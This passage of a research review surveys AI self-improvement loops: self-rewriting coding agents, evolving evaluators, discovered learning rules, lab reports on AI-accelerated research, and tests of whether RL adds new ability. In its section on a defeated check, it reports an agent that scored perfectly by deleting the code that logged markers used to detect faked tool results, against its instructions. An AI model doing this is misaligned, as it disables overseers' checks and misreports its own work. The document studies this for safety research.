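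Keeping the weights has risks too. TTT-Discover is designed without regard for average performance, and a model trained on 25,600 attempts at one inequality may be worse at other things. The additional weights from each run are small enough to store separately, which would leave the original model intact, but someone would still have to work out which ones to use on a new problem.

Written notes would be easier to carry over from one problem to the next, because people can read them and delete bad advice. But they can hold only what the model can put into words. Liu and colleagues also started every run with an empty memory, so their results don't show whether notes from one problem help with the next.

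## Applying the loop to an AI system's own code and training

TTT-Discover, AlphaProof and Guidance-TTT learn while they work on a problem. But people wrote the programs that run their models, chose the rules that update the weights, and decided how to train the models beforehand. Researchers are now handing parts of each job to AI. A system can rewrite the program around its own language model, search for a better learning algorithm, or help to build the model that will replace it. Any of these improvements could in principle lead to more, because a better system may also be better at finding the next one. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

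### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal version of this loop in *Goedel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine searches for a proof that a change to its own code would increase its expected reward, and makes the change only if it finds one. It can also rewrite its definition of success, but only if the rewrite is provably useful by the current definition, which prevents it from simply assigning itself bogus rewards. But nobody can prove such things about a practical AI system. Whether a new search tool helps a programming agent, for example, depends on the model's training and on the task.

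Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, each of which is a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and tools. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agents edit only the program. The first agent could do little more than run commands and overwrite whole files. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and few working offspring.
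2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

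Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

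Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later agent. The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because in that version improved agents never made the next change. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting agents modify themselves added 11 more. This is some evidence that better agents make better changes, but Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, and the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the third-row version.

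The improvements carried over to some other models but not all. The SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the search, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each.

### An agent that defeated its check

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a successful test result without running anything. The researchers had the program add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The agents could not see the checking code, and their instructions told them to leave the markers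 alone.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress on stopping the model from inventing tool results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that recorded the markers used for detection. The model kept inventing tool results, and the detector could no longer identify them. Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behavior when the agents could read the checking code.

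AdaEvolve's scheduling program exploited a gap that people had left in the evaluator. Here the agent created the gap, even though the evaluator was hidden, because the evaluator depended on something in the code the agent was allowed to edit.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a high-scoring agent is a good starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong. The scores that earlier systems used to choose which agents to modify correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants did in the long run.

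Their system instead scores an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks passed by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two offspring pass 4 and 2, while agent B passes 4 and its offspring pass 6 and 8. A scores higher than B individually, but its clade score, which includes its offspring's results, is 12/30 (40%), compared with 18/30 (60%) for B. The system would therefore usually build on B. Clade scores correlated with long-run success at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks.

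The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests one agent on one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using the budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead gives every new agent a whole batch of tasks. In a comparison on SWE-bench, the Huxley version scored 56.67%, while the Darwin version scored 53.33% and took 2.38 times as much computing time. The accuracy difference is two tasks out of 60, so the saving in computation is the more convincing result. When Wang and colleagues ran their best agent with a stronger model on a related benchmark, it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

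### Evolving the evaluator too

Both systems leave important parts to people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for proposing changes is fixed and hand-written. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable and extends the method beyond programming, but the test used to decide which agents are better stays the same.

A fixed test eventually stops being useful. In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe long searches that stalled because every candidate had become about equally good at the test. Their paper, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), presents a system that evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

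If the evaluator could change at any time, a higher score might reflect a more lenient evaluator rather than a better agent. The search therefore runs in stages, and in each stage one frozen evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, scores all the agents. Meanwhile, the search evolves new evaluators and compares their verdicts with a fixed set of known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a piece of code. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than the current one's. The system then erases the old evaluator's scores. When the researchers kept those scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents.

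They compared this with a version of the Huxley search whose evaluators never changed:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE agents ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Without evolved code, the same model scored 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, so rewriting the program around the model helped about as much as raising its reasoning effort from low to high.

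The other results are harder to interpret. The best paper writer and the best prover each came from searches at least four times as long as the baseline's. With a search budget similar to the baseline's, the paper writer's acceptance rate was still 38.8%, but the prover's grade was no better than the baseline's. No human reviewers read the papers. A human-designed prover earned full marks on 55.0% of the proofs, compared with 48.3% for the evolved one.

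The search corrected one evaluator's known bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted them up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted and rewarded its candidate replacements for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. Fixed answers such as these decisions keep the evaluators from drifting, but the researchers acknowledge that such answers also limit what the evaluators can learn.

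### Machine-discovered learning algorithms

All these agents kept the same model weights throughout. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a better rule for updating weights. They trained a population of agents in many environments while an outer process adjusted the learning rule so that agents using it would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it.

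In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved update rules written as ordinary code. Language models rewrote one part of a rule or combined two rules. To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned several standard techniques, including learning from the system's own estimates of future reward. After some tuning, the discovered rules were competitive with established methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization.

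Testing a learning rule takes a lot of computation because it requires training a system with it. Sygkounas and colleagues used each candidate rule in 25 training runs, on five small tasks such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot run. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics chips, so ten generations took over 12 days. Training even a modest language model 25 times for every candidate would take far more computation. Sygkounas and colleagues also scored each training run by its best performance, so a rule that worked briefly and then collapsed could still score well.

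GPT-5.2 proposed the better rules, but nobody used them to train GPT-5.2. The loop would close only if the discovered rules improved the system that discovers them.

### What a 1% saving adds up to

AlphaEvolve came closer to this when it improved the training of Gemini, the model that powers it. It sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one of the calculations in training, by 23% (a figure also given in Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*). Novikov and colleagues reported that the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

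Suppose each new model finds another 1% saving. After n savings, training takes 0.99ⁿ of the original time, which falls to one half when n is 69. At one saving every three months, that would take about 17 years. If the faster training also shortened each cycle in proportion, it would take about twelve and a half. And this assumes that the later savings are as easy to find as the first:

| Later savings | Result |
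|---|---|
| Each is 1% and takes the same amount of work | Training time halves after 69 savings |
| Each is 1% but takes 2% more work than the last | After 69 savings, research is twice as fast, but the next saving takes almost twice as long to find |
| Each is 10% smaller than the last | All the savings together never exceed 9.5% |

In the second row, research speeds up by about 1% per cycle, but the work needed to find the next improvement grows by 2%, so progress slows even though each model is better than the last. A loop accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires.

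Many small savings can still add up quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, an average speed-up of about 4% per improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it called the figure very uncertain. When it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, the two best found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's estimate, people would have found about 4% for that money, though newer models may do better than the ones tested.

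### What the laboratories report

AI companies now use their models throughout the work of building new ones. In an essay described by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and that the remaining bottleneck was choosing which research problems matter. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up a project. If writing code takes half of a project's time, doing it instantly only doubles the project's speed.

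OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of whole research tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, and agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

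In a Financial Times interview published on November 30, 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He didn't explain the method, and Xataka notes that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious, saying in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that AI already helps researchers with many parts of model development, but that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI".

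### METR's measurements

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a benchmark index that the company uses (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

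In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's own index also has weaknesses, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and uses comparison years in which progress may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell by how much, and argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

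METR also tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimates for programming tasks rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a very wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set.

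Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tasks are also much tidier than real research, and points out that the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

### Is the loop feeding on itself?

These reports are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence that the speed-up is causing further speed-ups. If better tools doubled the pace of research once and it then stayed at the new level, progress would be twice as fast as before, which is about what METR found at Anthropic. If each speed-up led to another, the models built at the doubled pace would raise it to three or four times the old rate, and their successors would raise it again. METR's main estimate can't distinguish these cases because it compares only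 one recent period with one earlier period.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the parts Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether improvements are getting harder to find.

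The test of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every change suggests a better experiment. A company could give similar research projects to teams using last year's model, this year's model and no AI at all. If each new model sped up research by a larger factor than the one before, and the company's overall progress also accelerated, there would be much stronger evidence of a self-feeding loop.

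### Safety concerns

Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that rewrites itself to score well on a benchmark may become worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. If the test ignores safety, small faults could grow over many generations, and the code could become too complicated for people to understand. The researchers ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no malicious behaviour in the generated agents. They also suggest preventing the agent from editing one part of the system, so that this part can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

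Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight because of the risk of losing control as systems become more capable (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, and writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with human extinction a likely result if it happens that fast. The same post acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

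OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, and says its own reporting doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's redactions show why such a rule would be hard to write. To judge the danger, the public needs to know what is speeding up AI research, but the same information could help other developers speed up their own research.

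## Checking whether a loop produced new ability

A model may score higher after a loop changes its weights or the program around it. The loop may have taught the model something new, or it may only have made the model more often give answers it could already produce. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation, and sharpening is one form of it.

An average score can't tell the two apart. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. If a problem's success rate is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives these averages over the two problems:

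| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks almost three times as good. From seven attempts onwards, the original model does better because it can still solve B. If training had instead raised the success rate on B from 0% to 2%, the trained model would have been ahead at any number of attempts, which would be a sign of new ability.

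### The case that training only elicits

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares such curves for base models and for versions trained by reinforcement learning on verified answers. The mathematics tests used three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

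On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, and the base model had solved all of those too. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B through a GRPO run and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
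| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lower variety explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still scored below the base model at large k. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its score at every k.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves, but a language model that began with random text would almost never earn a reward. It therefore has to start from what it learned in pretraining, and attempts that stray far from that usually fail.

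The results have exceptions. On MATH-500, the models trained with the six reinforcement-learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared all had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by at most 1.2 points. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

Some work from November 2026 still supports the elicitation view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence by itself, since it would be a single problem on a test the size of AIME. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internals and concludes that training changes which outputs are likely but not how the model represents arithmetic errors.

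### Lucky guesses

Pass@k at large k may reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would answer a problem correctly within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, while the trained model scored well even under the strictest check. A language model checked the reasoning, so these scores depend on that model's accuracy.

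Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, five of six had valid reasoning, excluding one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check in which most correct answers had valid reasoning.

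Guessing probably inflates the base models' curves in mathematics, but it can't easily explain the programming results, because a guessed program would almost never pass a full set of tests.

### Longer training and hidden gains

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. NVIDIA has studied longer training, which it calls ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes eight successive runs with a 1.5B model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The runs used a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version, which often let the model improve again.

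Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. This is good evidence that long training can keep improving a model if the problems are varied. It doesn't establish whether the training produced new ability, because eliciting ability the model already had also raises pass@1.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's attempts less varied.

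During ordinary training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Chance can cause some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

Their second experiment is more direct. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but here each failure had a fixed reward of −1, so training made the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, concentrates training on these problems:

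| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

On two other tests, the new method's pass@256 was about the same as the base model's. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems. The results therefore show that a model can be trained without losing the ability to solve problems the base model could solve, but they are weaker evidence that training lets the model solve many new ones.

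### When a solution counts as new

A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle produce almost any solution. Whether an ability is new therefore depends partly on how many attempts are realistic. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would succeed about 21% of the time. Training would have made the task practical just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

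A more careful check is to test whether a model has learned to combine skills. For example, a model that has learned separately to reverse a word and to remove its vowels could be asked to do one after the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Lifan Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, an 8B model trained on such pairs scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% for one trained on the original problems.

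Other experiments have found that training can fail to teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Training helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without these it didn't improve at all, although it could do each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

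These findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model that has never combined two skills may never succeed at a task that requires both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks to teach a model to combine skills, and finds that this also improves the individual skills.

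Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the structure of solutions to Countdown puzzles. Trained models solved puzzles whose solutions combined the numbers in patterns absent from training. This suggests that the models reused parts of earlier solutions, which pass@k alone would not have shown.

### Gains from random rewards

Some training gains don't require a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

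| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data.

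Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model did so in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Responses with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

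Random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else must strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They calculate that clipping favours text the model was already likely to produce. When they removed clipping, whether the model improved depended on chance.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame leaked test data for apparent gains on MATH-500. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a test released in May 2025. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on them. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from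 adapting to the prompt format. The untrained model already did much better without the usual chat formatting.

But leaks can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun to use more specialized data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later version had produced the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

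A third explanation is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, though this doesn't account for the OLMo result, in which both versions trained on the same answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### What this means for training without data

Many methods presented as training without human answers rely on results from Qwen models and older tests. TTRL, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 in experiments by Shao and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a large part of TTRL's gain may not have needed the majority votes it uses as rewards. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on other model families, it often gave no improvement.

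Absolute Zero improved a Llama model, though less than any of the Qwen models. Its training puzzles are new, so they can't have contained leaked answers, but leaked answers could still affect the test results. Running the same loop with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on Python's checks.

### Agents that fit their test

Searches over the program around a model can also appear to produce new ability when they haven't. On newer AIME problems, the scores of the agent designs that Gideoni and colleagues tested fell by at least about 5 points more than the scores of plain majority voting.

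Picking the highest of many noisy scores could account for a gap of about this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes over 60 passes through the 30 AIME problems to reduce the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points. With the three passes that ShinkaEvolve used, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. If a search tried 50 equally good designs, the best score would then be about 5 points above their true score on average.

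The researchers retested the chosen designs with ten passes and found lower scores on the 2024 problems too. ShinkaEvolve's designs were no better than those from random sampling. Even a design chosen after more thorough retesting only matched a majority vote of ten.

### A procedure for checking

A convincing test of a self-improvement loop would include these steps:

1. **Give the original model the same computing budget.** Chen and colleagues' training runs made about 1.2 million attempts. The base model could have used these to attempt each MATH-500 problem 2,400 times. Training is a one-off cost, so a fair report would also say how many problems the trained model must solve before it pays off. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted original. A majority vote and a run with random rewards are useful comparisons too.

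2. **Use several model families.** At least one should be a model that doesn't improve with random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and similar rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task but not on others, so researchers need to check this for each task.

3. **Test on problems newer than the model.** Freshly generated problems also work. For older tests, researchers can cut the problems short and see whether the model completes them from memory.

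4. **Draw pass@k curves and list the changes.** *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the original model solved and the trained one lost. A list of newly solved problems is just as important. No success in 256 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%, so problems that change status need more attempts.

5. **Repeat the training with different random seeds and report the average.** In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 runs with random rewards rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

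6. **Read the winning outputs.** Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two kinds of puzzle with a single best solution. Scores rose, but often because the models had learned superficial shortcuts. For agents and evolved programs, this step can also uncover reward hacking.

7. **Continue until the curves level off.** In Chen and colleagues' ordinary training, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A shorter run would have missed most of that loss. But a plateau may reflect the training settings rather than the model's limit, since NVIDIA's model improved again after several of its resets.
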